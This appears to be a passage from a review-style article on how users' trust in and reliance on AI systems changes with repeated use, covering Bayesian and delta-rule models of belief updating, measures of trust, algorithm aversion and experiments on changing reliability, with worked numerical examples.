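# How users build or lose trust in an AI system whose behaviour changes over repeated use

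## What trust, reliance and ownership mean, and how an AI system's behaviour changes

Trust in an AI system is a user's attitude towards a tool whose output the user cannot fully check. Engineers and psychologists first studied such attitudes among pilots and factory operators who worked with automatic controls. From about 2020, many experiments extended this work to people who take advice from AI. A user's trust changes with experience. Current chatbots and coding assistants change as well, because providers adjust the products and replace the models inside them, so what a user has learned about a system may be wrong a few months later.

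A programmer who uses a coding assistant every day might read its suggestions line by line in the first week. The suggestions are good, and by the fourth week she accepts most of them after a glance. In the fifth week, two of her programs fail because of code the assistant wrote. She cannot tell whether the assistant has got worse, her tasks have got harder, or she has had bad luck, and the provider has not announced any changes.

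### Trust, reliance and calibration

The assistant's *reliability* is the share of cases in which its output is right or good enough. The programmer does not know this figure. Her impression of how well the assistant does, which may be wrong, is its *perceived performance*.

The programmer's trust is a separate concept. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives one of the most widely used definitions, describing trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Both conditions matter. If the programmer had tests that caught every error without taking her any time or effort, a bad suggestion could not hurt her, so she would not need to trust the system.

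*Reliance* means following the system's output, accepting it, or delegating a task to it. Lee and See connect the terms using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Perceived performance is a belief, trust is an attitude, and reliance is a behaviour. Trust and reliance sometimes diverge because circumstances can prevent users from acting on their intentions.

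| | She relies on the assistant | She does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | She accepts its code after a glance because it has usually been right. | She writes the fix by hand because describing the task would take longer. |
| **Low trust** | She accepts code that she doubts because the deadline is tonight and no colleague is free. | She rejects the suggestion and writes her own. |

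Users may have to rely on a system even when they have little trust in it, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. Lee and See describe the opposite case, in which an operator trusts the automation but lacks the time to engage it, or finds that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People also rely on language models to reduce their workload or to explore what the models can do, according to Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. So if users keep accepting a system's output at the same rate after it gets worse, that is only weak evidence that they still trust it.

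*Overreliance* means accepting outputs that are wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting outputs that are right. *Calibration* is the match between a user's trust or reliance and the system's actual reliability. A user can look well calibrated overall and still judge individual outputs badly. Suppose the assistant makes 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right, and the programmer accepts 80 without regard to quality. She will accept about 64 right suggestions and 16 wrong ones, and reject 16 that were right. Her acceptance rate equals the assistant's reliability, yet she has made about 32 mistakes. If reliability then drops to 60 per cent and her habits stay the same, she will still accept 80 suggestions, but about 32 of them will be wrong, twice as many as before.

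Lee and See offer two further terms that are useful for a system that changes. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. With poor resolution, a large change in the system's capability produces only a small change in trust. *Temporal specificity* is how closely trust tracks capability from moment to moment. If a programmer's trust reflects only the assistant's average performance over her long experience with it, her trust has low temporal specificity and may stay near its old level for weeks after the assistant gets worse.

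*Psychological ownership* is the feeling that something is one's own, whether or not one legally owns it. The programmer may feel it towards the code, even if the assistant wrote most of it. She may also feel it towards the assistant if she has spent weeks writing instructions for it and learning how to phrase her requests. Ownership is distinct from trust, because she can feel that a program is hers and still doubt that it works.

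### Which part of trust moves with use

A person's trust in a system depends partly on the person and the circumstances. Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies from 101 papers in *Trust in automation*, which has the same main title as Lee and See's earlier review, and sorted the sources of variation in trust into three layers. *Dispositional trust* is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which varies with factors such as culture, age and personality. *Situational trust* depends on current circumstances. For a driver in an automated car, *Trust in automated vehicles* lists the weather, a manoeuvre such as overtaking, and the driver's self-confidence. *Learned trust* is based on what the user knows about the particular system.

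Learned trust is the layer that changes with use. Users have some of it before they first try a product, because they have already heard about it. Yu, Conway and colleagues (2017), in *User Trust Dynamics*, describe this initial trust as knowledge from reputation or brand, which users then revise as they experience the system's performance. When a provider announces a new version, users are partly back at the start and have to decide how much their experience with the old version still counts. The layers are also hard for an observer to tell apart. If the programmer's fifth week brought harder tasks and a tighter deadline, her trust might have fallen for situational reasons even if the assistant was as good as before.

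### How a system's behaviour shifts

An AI system's answers can vary even when the system itself has not changed. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same request can produce a good answer one day and a poor one the next. A user who adjusted their trust after every output would mostly be reacting to chance. Even over several tasks, this variation is hard to tell from a real decline. If an assistant is right 80 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, a batch of ten tasks will contain four or more failures about 12 per cent of the time. If its reliability then falls to 60 per cent, about 38 per cent of such batches will still contain three or fewer failures.

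Reliability can also change over time. Some systems improve by learning from their users' corrections. Others get worse because something outside the model changes. For example, a coding assistant gets worse at using a software library when the library changes and the model's training data predate the new version.

Providers can change how an AI system behaves without changing the underlying model or the name users see. They may change how much the model reasons by default before it answers, which parts of a conversation it keeps, or the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's own. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change of each kind that the company made to Claude Code, its coding assistant, in March and April 2026.

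The largest change is replacing the model itself, as OpenAI did in August 2025 when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. A new model can be more reliable overall and still fail on tasks that its predecessor handled. A *compatible update* is a new version that stays right wherever the old version was right. An *unannounced change* is a change in behaviour that the provider does not tell users about, so they can discover it only from the outputs.

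To discover it, users need *outcome feedback*, which is information from outside the system on whether an output was correct, such as a failed test or a colleague's review. Participants in laboratory studies often get this feedback within seconds of every decision, but a programmer may get it weeks later or never, because some faulty code runs without visible problems.

### How researchers measure trust over time

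The most common way to measure trust in older research was a questionnaire at the end of the experiment. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, call this a snapshot view and object that two users can give the same rating at one moment while one's trust is rising and the other's is falling. In their experiment, 75 people completed 40 rounds of a picture-recognition task with an automated aid. After each round they learned whether their final answer was correct and then marked their trust on a line, which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 100. The researchers subtracted each rating from the next to get 39 changes in trust per person, and could compare each change with what the aid had just done. A drawback is that rating trust 40 times probably makes people watch the aid more closely than they would at work.

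Other researchers observe behaviour. The *agreement fraction* is the share of decisions in which the user's answer matches the system's, and the *switch fraction* is the share in which the user changes an initial answer after seeing the advice. For numerical answers, the *weight of advice* measures how far the user moves towards the system's figure. A programmer who expects a job to take 10 hours, sees an estimate of 20 and settles on 14 has moved 4 hours across a 10-hour gap, a weight of 0.4. The rate at which users follow advice over a series of trials tracks their reliance. Yu and colleagues recorded this rate and also collected a seven-point trust rating after every trial.

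These measures have known weaknesses. Agreement also counts cases where the user would have given the same answer without the AI. Measuring switching requires an initial answer, which few people write down before they ask a chatbot. Raees and Papangelis add that neither measure shows whether the user was right to follow the advice, and that few studies examine how reliance develops over time. Logs of real conversations avoid the artificial setting, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they show little of what users privately believe or later decide.

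A researcher can also ask users, before they see the next answer, how likely it is to be correct. This measures perceived performance more directly than trust, because it leaves out what the user stands to lose. The estimate has the advantage of using the same unit as the system's reliability. If a user expects 75 per cent of answers to be correct and 60 per cent are, the user overestimates reliability by 15 percentage points. A trust rating of five out of seven can't be compared this way because it has no clear equivalent in reliability.

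These measures work best when answers are right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that in extended work with a language model, there may be no single point at which the user accepts or rejects anything, and a user may keep one sentence of an output and discard the next. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (Hossain and Nawmi, 2026) therefore uses self-report, with a 20-item questionnaire on how students use the tools, tested on 382 undergraduates. The questionnaire separates kinds of reliance, such as critical evaluation and wholesale outsourcing, but it depends on students describing their own habits accurately.

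*User Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf, 2016) shows what a final trust rating can miss. Fifteen postgraduates and university staff worked through an interview transcript with AutoCoder, a program that assigns thematic labels to passages of text. Only some of them saw explanations of why the program had chosen each label. All of them rated their trust in the program on a seven-point scale, at regular intervals and again at the end, and spoke their thoughts aloud throughout.

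Trust started low in both groups. Among participants who saw explanations, it peaked in the middle of the task and then fell back to its starting level, while among those who did not, it only declined. The two groups did not differ significantly in overall trust, and Holliday and colleagues warn that a researcher with only the last questionnaire could easily have concluded that explanations had no effect. The spoken comments suggest that the groups were also judging different things. Participants who saw explanations talked about whether the program was improving, and one of them decided after the peak that he had been "a bit optimistic". Those without explanations repeatedly said that they could not see how the program reached its decisions.

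The study is too small to establish what effect explanations have. The session lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and the published paths are from only four people. The researchers chose them for their rich comments and considered them representative of their groups. The point about measurement still holds, because one case in which trust rose and fell back between the first and last ratings is enough to support it.

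Researchers disagree about why trust changes over repeated use. Some argue that users estimate a system's reliability from its outputs, and that their trust rises and falls with that estimate. Others argue that failures affect trust more than successes do, and early experience more than later experience, so trust can stay too high or too low long after the system has changed. Still others argue that trust depends on what users expected of the system, the effort they have put into it, and the habits and attachment they have formed.

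## The view that users learn a system's reliability from experience

If users estimate a system's reliability from its outputs, their estimate should rise after each success they can check and fall after each failure. With enough outputs, the estimate should approach the system's true reliability, and trust and reliance should follow. This is consistent with Yu and colleagues' finding that participants' final trust matched the accuracy of the system they had used. Users need outcome feedback to learn this way. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted to the quality of an adviser's advice only when they learned the correct answers.

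One attraction of this view is that it predicts how far and in which direction a belief should move after each outcome. Researchers can therefore compare people's estimates with an exact benchmark.

### The Beta-Bernoulli rule

The usual benchmark treats the system like a biased coin. Each output is right with some fixed probability, which the user does not know and has to estimate. Statisticians call a right-or-wrong outcome of this kind a Bernoulli trial, and they describe the user's uncertainty about the probability with a curve called a beta distribution. The user's best estimate is then:

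belief = (S × prior mean + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

The prior mean is the reliability the user expected before seeing any outputs. S is the weight of that expectation, measured in outputs. If S is 10, the user holds the expectation as firmly as if it came from 10 earlier outputs.

Suppose the programmer has heard that about 70 per cent of the assistant's suggestions work, and she gives this report a weight of 10, so that it counts as 7 successes and 3 failures. If the first three suggestions then fail, her belief drops to 7/13, or 0.54. If instead 40 of her first 50 suggestions work, her belief rises to 47/60, or 0.78, and three further failures lower it only to 47/63, or 0.75. The same three failures lower her belief by 16 percentage points at the start and by fewer than 4 after 50 suggestions.

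Users who are slow to revise their trust can therefore be rational. An experienced user who dismisses three failures may be complacent, or she may have seen enough successes to know that three failures mean little. Her reaction alone does not show which is true.

Each outcome moves the belief by the gap between the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure) and the current belief, divided by S plus the number of outcomes so far. When the belief is 0.78 after 50 suggestions, one failure lowers it by about 0.013 and one success raises it by about 0.004. Failures have more than three times the effect of successes here, even for an unbiased user, because a failure is more surprising when the system is usually right. A larger effect from failures is therefore not evidence against this view. To show a bias, a researcher has to find that failures lower trust by more than the formula predicts.

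Under the assumption that reliability is fixed, an old outcome is as informative as a new one, so the order of outcomes does not affect the user's final belief. A user who sees ten failures and then forty successes should reach the same belief as a user who sees forty successes and then ten failures.

### Learning about a system that changes

That assumption is wrong for systems that providers update every few weeks. Suppose the assistant's reliability drops to 50 per cent just after the programmer has seen its first 50 suggestions. After another 50 suggestions, half of them failures, she still estimates its reliability at 65 per cent. She would need to see about 280 suggestions after the drop before her estimate came within 5 percentage points of the true rate. The longer she had used the assistant before the drop, the longer this would take.

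The standard solution is to discount old evidence. Before adding each new outcome, the user multiplies the weight of everything she already knows by a number below 1, such as 0.9. With 0.9, an outcome from ten tasks ago counts for about a third as much as a new one. The total weight of her evidence levels off at the equivalent of 10 new outcomes, and from then on each new outcome makes up a tenth of her belief. Psychologists call this a *delta rule*. The new belief is the old belief plus a fixed fraction of the prediction error, the difference between the outcome and what the user expected.

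Forgetting quickly makes a user's belief less stable, because she reacts to chance as well as to real changes, however long she has used the system. The following calculation compares two users who both start from a belief of 0.78.

| | Keeps all evidence | Discounts by 0.9 per task |
|---|---|---|
| Belief after three failures in a row | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Tasks needed to come within 5 points of the truth after a drop to 50% | About 280 | About 17 |
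| Typical random error in belief after 500 tasks at a steady 80% | About 2 points | About 9 points |

How heavily users should discount past evidence depends on how often the system changes, which they rarely know. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* illustrates the difficulty with a trader who predicts a stock price. When the average price jumps from 10 dollars to 20, a fixed learning rate that worked well before the jump does badly just after it. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) tested a setting without human users, in which language models negotiated repeatedly and a formula scored how far each should trust the others. Multiplying the weight of past evidence by 0.9 after each round exposed 91.0 per cent of the bad actors, compared with 89.8 per cent without discounting. A multiplier of 0.5 exposed 86.5 per cent and nearly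 doubled misidentifications. The differences in detection rates are small, but the heavier discount performed worse than no discount.

People could avoid the dilemma by learning at two speeds, and the best direct test suggests that many do something like this. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with an automated aid. After each decision, the students saw the correct answer and estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be right. In seven of the eight groups, the aid's reliability changed without warning during the experiment. Strickland and colleagues fitted eight models to each student's estimates, including the Beta-Bernoulli rule that assumes fixed reliability.

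Among students whose data clearly favoured one model, that rule was the best description of only 0 to 9 per cent, depending on the group. The most successful model in seven groups was a delta rule that keeps two estimates, one updated slowly and the other quickly. In this model, the student reports the slow estimate unless the two differ widely, a sign that the system may have changed, and then switches to the fast one.

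The average fitted values in one group show how abruptly a user's reported belief can change. After each outcome, the slow learner closed 3 per cent of the gap between its estimate and that outcome, and the fast learner closed 35 per cent. The reported belief followed the slow learner unless the two estimates differed by more than 0.31, in which case it followed the fast one. If the belief started at 0.80, one failure would lower it to 0.78, a second in a row would lower it to 0.34, and a single success would then restore it to 0.76. A user like this reacts quickly to a real decline but also often reacts when there has been none.

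These results count against the fixed-reliability formula and in favour of the broader view, because a two-speed learner still learns from outcomes. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, report a result that is harder to explain. They had 80 people judge whether images contained more orange or more blue. An automated assistant gave them advice, and they saw the correct answer after every trial. For one group the assistant's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent in steps of 10 points, with 50 trials at each level. For the other group it fell from 100 to 50 per cent.

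Even a user who never discounted anything should have shifted by about 20 points over those 300 trials. Both groups also saw the same total number of successes, so under the Beta-Bernoulli rule they should have finished with the same belief. But Holland and Neyedli found no significant change in trust across the blocks in either group, and those who started with the reliable assistant trusted it more throughout.

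One possible explanation is that the studies asked different questions. Holland and Neyedli asked participants how much they agreed with the statement "I can trust the automated system", whereas the students in the ship experiments gave a probability. People may revise their estimate of a system's accuracy while their general attitude towards it does not change. If so, the learning view describes perceived performance better than it describes trust.

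### Learning what an AI's confidence means

Users can learn more than a system's overall reliability. Many systems attach confidence scores to their answers, and these scores are often too high or too low. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for these errors.

Their 200 participants each completed 50 trials. In each trial, they watched a one-second animation of moving coloured dots, saw which colour an AI had picked as the most numerous and how confident it was, and judged whether the AI was right. They then learned whether their judgement was correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots and the AI was right half the time in every condition, so neither looking harder nor always accepting the AI's answer would beat chance. Participants could do better only by working out what the confidence scores meant.

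Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions.

| Condition | What the AI's confidence meant | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above 50%, the AI was probably right | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfidence | The AI was probably right only above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfidence | The AI was probably right above 25% | 62% | 88% |
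| Reverse confidence | The AI was more often right when its confidence was low | 42% | 69% |

People in the overconfidence condition at first accepted 62 per cent of the AI's wrong answers. By the last ten trials, they accepted 19 per cent of wrong answers and 92 per cent of right ones. They had learned a good deal in about nine minutes, though an ideal observer using the confidence scores could have judged 97 per cent of answers correctly.

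Li and Steyvers also built a cognitive model of how people made these judgements. It has two quantities that change with experience. *Baseline trust* is how far a person believes the AI regardless of the score, and *confidence sensitivity* is how much weight they give to differences in the score. The model combines them as follows:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = baseline trust + sensitivity × log-odds of the AI's confidence

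The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), which is zero at 50 per cent. After each trial, baseline trust and sensitivity both shift in proportion to the prediction error. In the overconfidence condition, average baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while average sensitivity rose from about 0.55 to about 2.8. With those averages, a reported confidence of 60 per cent would have meant about a 70 per cent chance of being right at the start and about a 32 per cent chance by the end.

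Separating a user's overall trust in the AI from their attention to its confidence is useful because two users can make the same mistakes for different reasons. One may distrust the AI in general, while another trusts it enough but ignores the difference between a confident answer and a hesitant one. Researchers would not be able to distinguish these users from the accuracy figures alone.

In the fitted model, people using the overconfident AI adjusted their baseline trust more after wrong answers than after right ones (learning rates of 0.46 and 0.29). With the underconfident AI, the pattern reversed (0.14 and 0.51). If people just reacted more strongly to bad news, failures should have had the larger effect in both conditions. Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from the outcomes that reveal most about how the AI's confidence is off. This supports the learning view, provided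 the model is roughly right. Its predictions matched 75 per cent of individual judgements.

Reverse confidence was by far the hardest condition. Li and Steyvers classed participants as non-learners if they were right on no more than 60 per cent of trials 31 to 50. In the reverse condition 44 per cent were non-learners, against fewer than 15 per cent in each of the others. These non-learners had mostly stopped using the scores, with a final sensitivity close to zero, and had not discovered that they could read them backwards. Learners had much higher learning rates for sensitivity, but this finding is partly circular because Li and Steyvers grouped people by their later accuracy.

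The meaning of the scores never changed within a session, and participants received feedback after every trial. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can learn a stable pattern, including a distorted one. It does not test what happens when a provider changes how confident a model sounds after users have learned to read it. The reverse condition hints that users might struggle to adjust, since it required people to abandon an assumption they had brought with them and many never did.

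### How closely reported beliefs follow the benchmark

To compare people directly with the Beta-Bernoulli rule, researchers need to know each person's S. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) obtained it by asking people before each task how likely the AI was to be right, and what their estimate would be after one correct answer and after one incorrect answer. Under the rule, the gap between the last two estimates equals 1 / (S + 1). Someone whose estimate would rise to 73 per cent after a correct answer or fall to 64 per cent after an incorrect one has an S of about 10.

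In the experiment, 240 participants used the same simulated AI to find grammatical errors, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. The AI was right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel and 90 per cent on pictures. Each participant did 10 trials of each task, 7,200 in all. On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or delegate to the AI, saw the correct answer, and then stated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

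Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the benchmark rule required (the slope in the main analysis was 0.52, where 1 would mean full agreement). For every 10 additional points of belief in the AI's accuracy, the odds that a participant delegated rose by roughly 17 to 20 per cent.

In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed their team's data and found that 67.3 per cent of belief reports did not change at all after feedback. Among reports that did change, the slope was 0.949, close to the full Bayesian step. The slope over all the data they could classify was 0.494, which on its own could be read as people cautiously taking in half of what each outcome tells them.

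The researchers calculated the second figure using only the reports that changed, which raises the average change regardless of what people were really doing. The figure therefore does not support the conclusion that people learn almost perfectly whenever they pay attention.

The effect can be large. Suppose a person starts at 70 per cent with an S of 10 and sees three failures. The rule lowers the belief to 64, 58 and then 54. If the person's private belief falls by only 2 points each time, to 68, 66 and 64, and they report it to the nearest 5, their reports will be 70, 65 and 65. Only the second report moves, and it falls by 5 points where the rule gives a fall of 5.3, a ratio of 0.94. Yet over the three failures, the person's private belief has moved just over a third as far as it should under the rule.

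Biswas and colleagues call the higher figure descriptive. An unchanged report might come from a belief that did not change, a change too small to bother reporting, or fatigue after 20 or 30 rounds of the same question. Strickland and colleagues point out that a slider that starts at the person's previous answer makes it easier to leave that answer alone, so reports can change in steps even when the belief changes smoothly. In the ship experiments, the slider returned to 50 before each answer.

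In some cases, unchanged reports do look like a failure to learn. Participants whose reports never changed in 30 trials had received feedback as surprising as everyone else's. Their estimates of the AI's accuracy were off by an average of about 30 points at both the start and end of a task, while the others had reduced their average error to 21 points by the end. Larger surprises also made participants more likely to change their reports, as the learning view would predict.

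The benchmark is also uncertain because it depends on people's answers to hypothetical questions, many of which were unusable. Of the 720 blocks of 10 trials, 216 had to use an assumed weight (S) of 10 for people's prior expectations. If the true weight in those blocks was 21, a Bayesian's first step would be half as large as the benchmark's, and people who learned fully would appear to learn too little. The two papers show that people's reports move towards the evidence, but on average by less than the benchmark. They do not show how much of the shortfall comes from how people learn and how much from how they report what they have learned.

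Participants also carried beliefs from one task to the next. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task went with an opening belief about 3 points higher in the next. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational standard. That seems too strict, because participants had to base their opening belief on something, and the same AI's record in one task might reasonably be evidence of how it would do in another. When a provider replaces a model but keeps the name, users will probably carry over some of their beliefs about the old one, though this experiment did not test a replacement.

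### Whether one rule can describe everyone

Averages can hide people who do not learn this way. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, looked for such people among 130 participants in a simulated surveillance task. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while searching drone photographs for human figures, helped by an automated threat detector that was right 62 to 70 per cent of the time. After each of 100 trials, they saw whether the detector had been right and rated their trust in it.

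Chung and Yang fitted each person's ratings with a version of the Beta model in which successes and failures can have different weights. They then grouped people by their average trust and by how far their ratings differed from the model's predictions. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) had already used the same kind of model for trust in robots.

Participants fell into three types. The 91 *Bayesian decision makers* had fairly high trust, and the model predicted their ratings well, with a typical error of about 6 points on a 100-point scale. The 25 *disbelievers* had very low trust throughout. The trust of the 14 *oscillators* swung widely, and the model's predictions of their ratings were off by about 24 points.

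The classification of 70 per cent of people as Bayesian is consistent with the learning view but hardly demonstrates it. People whose trust barely moves are easy to predict, and the average fitted values for the Bayesian group imply a prior belief with the weight of roughly 170 trials. With those values, 100 trials with a detector that was right 66 per cent of the time would move trust from about 0.64 to 0.66. These participants may have started with roughly the right level of trust and kept it. The detector's reliability also stayed constant for each person, so none of them had to notice a change.

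The model predicted the disbelievers' ratings almost as well as those of the Bayesian group, with an error of about 6 points. The two groups differed in their fitted values. The disbelievers started with trust of about 0.18, and a failure counted for 15 times as much as a success. They also checked the photographs themselves on 78 per cent of trials, compared with 51 per cent for the Bayesian group. Only the oscillators, about one person in nine, clearly did not fit the model.

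A person's type is also hard to predict. Chung and Yang trained a decision tree to do so from seven traits, including neuroticism, extraversion and expectations of the technology, and it was right 70 per cent of the time. Guessing "Bayesian decision maker" for everyone in the study would have been right just as often, although the tree did identify some members of the smaller groups.

The learning view can account for much of this variety by letting people differ in their priors and learning rates, as the ship experiments also suggest they do. But each such allowance makes the view harder to refute. If a failure can count 15 times as much as a success, the formula still fits the ratings, but the belief it describes no longer approaches the system's true reliability. With those weights, trust in a detector that is right two times in three would eventually fall to about 0.12.

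## The view that failures and early experience outweigh later evidence

In Chung and Yang's experiment, a minority of people weighed failures far more heavily than successes. Other researchers think most users do this to some degree, lowering their trust after a failure by more than the evidence warrants. They also think first experiences with a system shape trust long after the system has changed. These two claims need separate evidence, because a user might react strongly to every failure but forget it within a week, or judge failures fairly at first but never revise that impression.

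### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to prefer a human forecaster to a more accurate algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, named this tendency and argued that seeing the algorithm make mistakes is one of its main causes. The algorithms they studied were statistical formulas fitted to past data, far simpler than current AI systems.

In the first of their five studies, 361 people used application data to predict how well business students had done. One group first saw 15 of a model's forecasts alongside the true results, another made 15 forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for predicting ten more students' results. People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, although it would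 have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts.

The pattern recurred when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, although their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83 per cent of those who watched both forecasters saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison, even those who had seen the model do better were significantly less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform.

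Unbiased learning would explain part of this. Someone who expects a formula to be nearly perfect should think less of it after seeing its first errors. But participants were choosing between two forecasters, and those who had watched both became less likely to choose the model, despite direct evidence that it was the better one. In the first study, average confidence in the model was also lower among people who had seen only the model perform (2.49 out of 5) than among those who had seen neither forecaster (3.04), but seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

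The main limit of these studies for understanding repeated use is that participants made a single choice, after 10 or 15 forecasts at most, about a model that never changed. They also had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none. A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output even slightly. Programmers who can edit an assistant's code may therefore be more forgiving than people who had to stake a bonus on a formula.

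### What one failure costs

Yu and colleagues measured trust after each output. Twenty-one people, mostly university students, played quality inspectors in a drinking-glass factory. On each trial, a warning light from an automatic monitor was their only information about whether a glass was faulty. They passed the glass or sent it for examination, then saw its true condition, gained or lost a fictitious 100 dollars, and rated their trust in the monitor from 1 to 7.

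Participants worked with four monitors, each for 30 trials. The first monitor was always right. The other three, which came in random order, were right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time. Yu and colleagues rescaled each person's ratings so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. They left out repeated ratings at either end of the scale, where a further change in trust could not register.

On this scale, one failure lowered trust by 0.17 on average, two in a row by 0.32 and three in a row by 0.58. Four successes in a row raised it by 0.203 and five by 0.205, so the fifth added almost nothing. Yu and colleagues conclude that trust is easier to destroy than to build, and that each further failure lowers it more than the one before.

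The second conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The first failure produced a drop of 0.17, the second a further 0.15 and the third a further 0.26, so only the third failure supports the claim that the loss accelerates. Runs of three failures were also rare. If errors occurred independently, the 21 participants would have seen only about 20 such runs in total, compared with about 380 individual failures, and about three quarters of those runs would have come from the least accurate monitor.

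The difference between failures and successes is also weaker evidence than it appears. The table compares the participants with an unbiased user who follows the delta rule, with trust at 0.77 and a learning rate of 22 per cent.

| Run of outcomes | Change in participants' trust | Change for the unbiased user |
|---|---|---|
| One failure | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Two failures | −0.32 | −0.30 |
| Three failures | −0.58 | −0.40 |
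| Five successes | +0.21 | +0.16 |

The unbiased user has the same learning rate for both outcomes but still loses more trust after a failure than they gain after a success, as under the Beta-Bernoulli rule. I chose the two starting values to match the effect of one failure, so the first row agrees by design. But the second row also agrees closely, and only the third failure reduced trust clearly more than it would for an unbiased user.

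Trust also changed less as people became familiar with a monitor. Failures lowered trust less in later trials, while successes raised it most between about the 10th and 18th trials and less after that. Yu and colleagues call this the inertia of trust. Users should revise their trust more slowly as they accumulate evidence, so this inertia need not be a bias.

By the last five trials, average trust in the four monitors had a correlation of 0.9996 with their accuracy. That figure comes from only four averages, one for each monitor, and averaging over 21 people removes most of the differences between individuals. The correlation would also be just as high if everyone's trust were well below the monitor's accuracy, as long as trust rose evenly with accuracy.

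Participants also knew that each of the four blocks used a different monitor. The experiment therefore shows how people form trust in a new system, not how they react when a system they already know gets better or worse. The programmer whose assistant changes overnight gets no such notice, and she judges its next suggestions based on weeks of experience with it.

### The accuracy at which trust holds steady

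Trust in the 70 per cent monitor declined over its 30 trials, while trust in the 80 per cent monitor did not. Yu and colleagues suggest that a system needs an accuracy somewhere between these figures to keep its users' trust. A short derivation gives a similar answer. Suppose that each success adds an amount G to trust, each failure removes an amount L, and the system is right with probability p. The average change per output is then:

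average change = p × G − (1 − p) × L

Trust holds steady when this is zero, which happens at:

break-even accuracy = L / (G + L)

In the experiment, a failure lowered trust by 0.17 (L). Four successes together raised it by about 0.2, so if each added the same amount, a success raised trust by 0.05 (G). The break-even accuracy is then 0.17 / 0.22, or 77 per cent. This result depends heavily on the assumption of equal gains. Trust did not rise significantly after the second success in a row, so a single success may have added more than 0.05. If it added 0.10, the break-even accuracy would be 63 per cent.

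In the experiment, trust in the imperfect monitors settled at intermediate levels, which were higher for the more accurate monitors. Constant steps cannot fully explain this, however. With constant steps, trust would rise to the top of the scale for any system above the break-even point and fall to the bottom for any system below it. A system that was right 78 per cent of the time would end up as trusted as one that was right 99 per cent of the time.

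The steps must therefore shrink as trust approaches either end of the scale. One way to model this is to let each success close a fraction a of the distance to full trust, and each failure close a fraction b of the distance to zero. Gains and losses then balance at:

resting trust = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

| Accuracy | Resting trust if failures and successes weigh the same (b = a) | Resting trust if failures weigh three times as much (b = 3a) |
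|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If successes and failures carry equal weight, trust settles at the system's accuracy, as the learning view predicts. If failures weigh more, trust settles lower but does not collapse. The level at which it settles depends on the system's accuracy, and trust declines only if it starts above that level. Participants' trust in the three imperfect monitors began at about 0.6, which is well above the level in the right-hand column for 70 per cent accuracy and close to the one for 80 per cent. The apparent threshold may therefore reflect how much trust people started with. If so, a product with a strong reputation would need to be more accurate than an unknown one to keep its users' trust from falling.

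Under the same formula, if accuracy falls from 90 to 80 per cent, resting trust falls by 0.10 for a user who weighs outcomes equally and by 0.18 for a user who weighs failures three times as heavily as successes.

### Early experience with a system that changes

To test whether early experience persists, researchers have to change the system while people are using it. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) did this in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, with 98 people and the orange-and-blue task that Holland and Neyedli later used. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the other.

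Trust declined in both groups, even during the period when the improving aid was always right. In a second experiment, 49 people started with an aid that was right 70 per cent of the time and became perfect by the fourth of six blocks. Their trust rose over those four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to recover once people have used an unreliable system, and they advise against introducing automation before it is reliable enough.

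That conclusion is less secure because participants had little chance of noticing that the aid had improved. They never learned the correct answers, and they saw each image for only 1.2 seconds, although it was 51 per cent one colour and 49 per cent the other. Dalhousie University, where the team works, accepts in a summary of the research that the lack of feedback contributed to the result.

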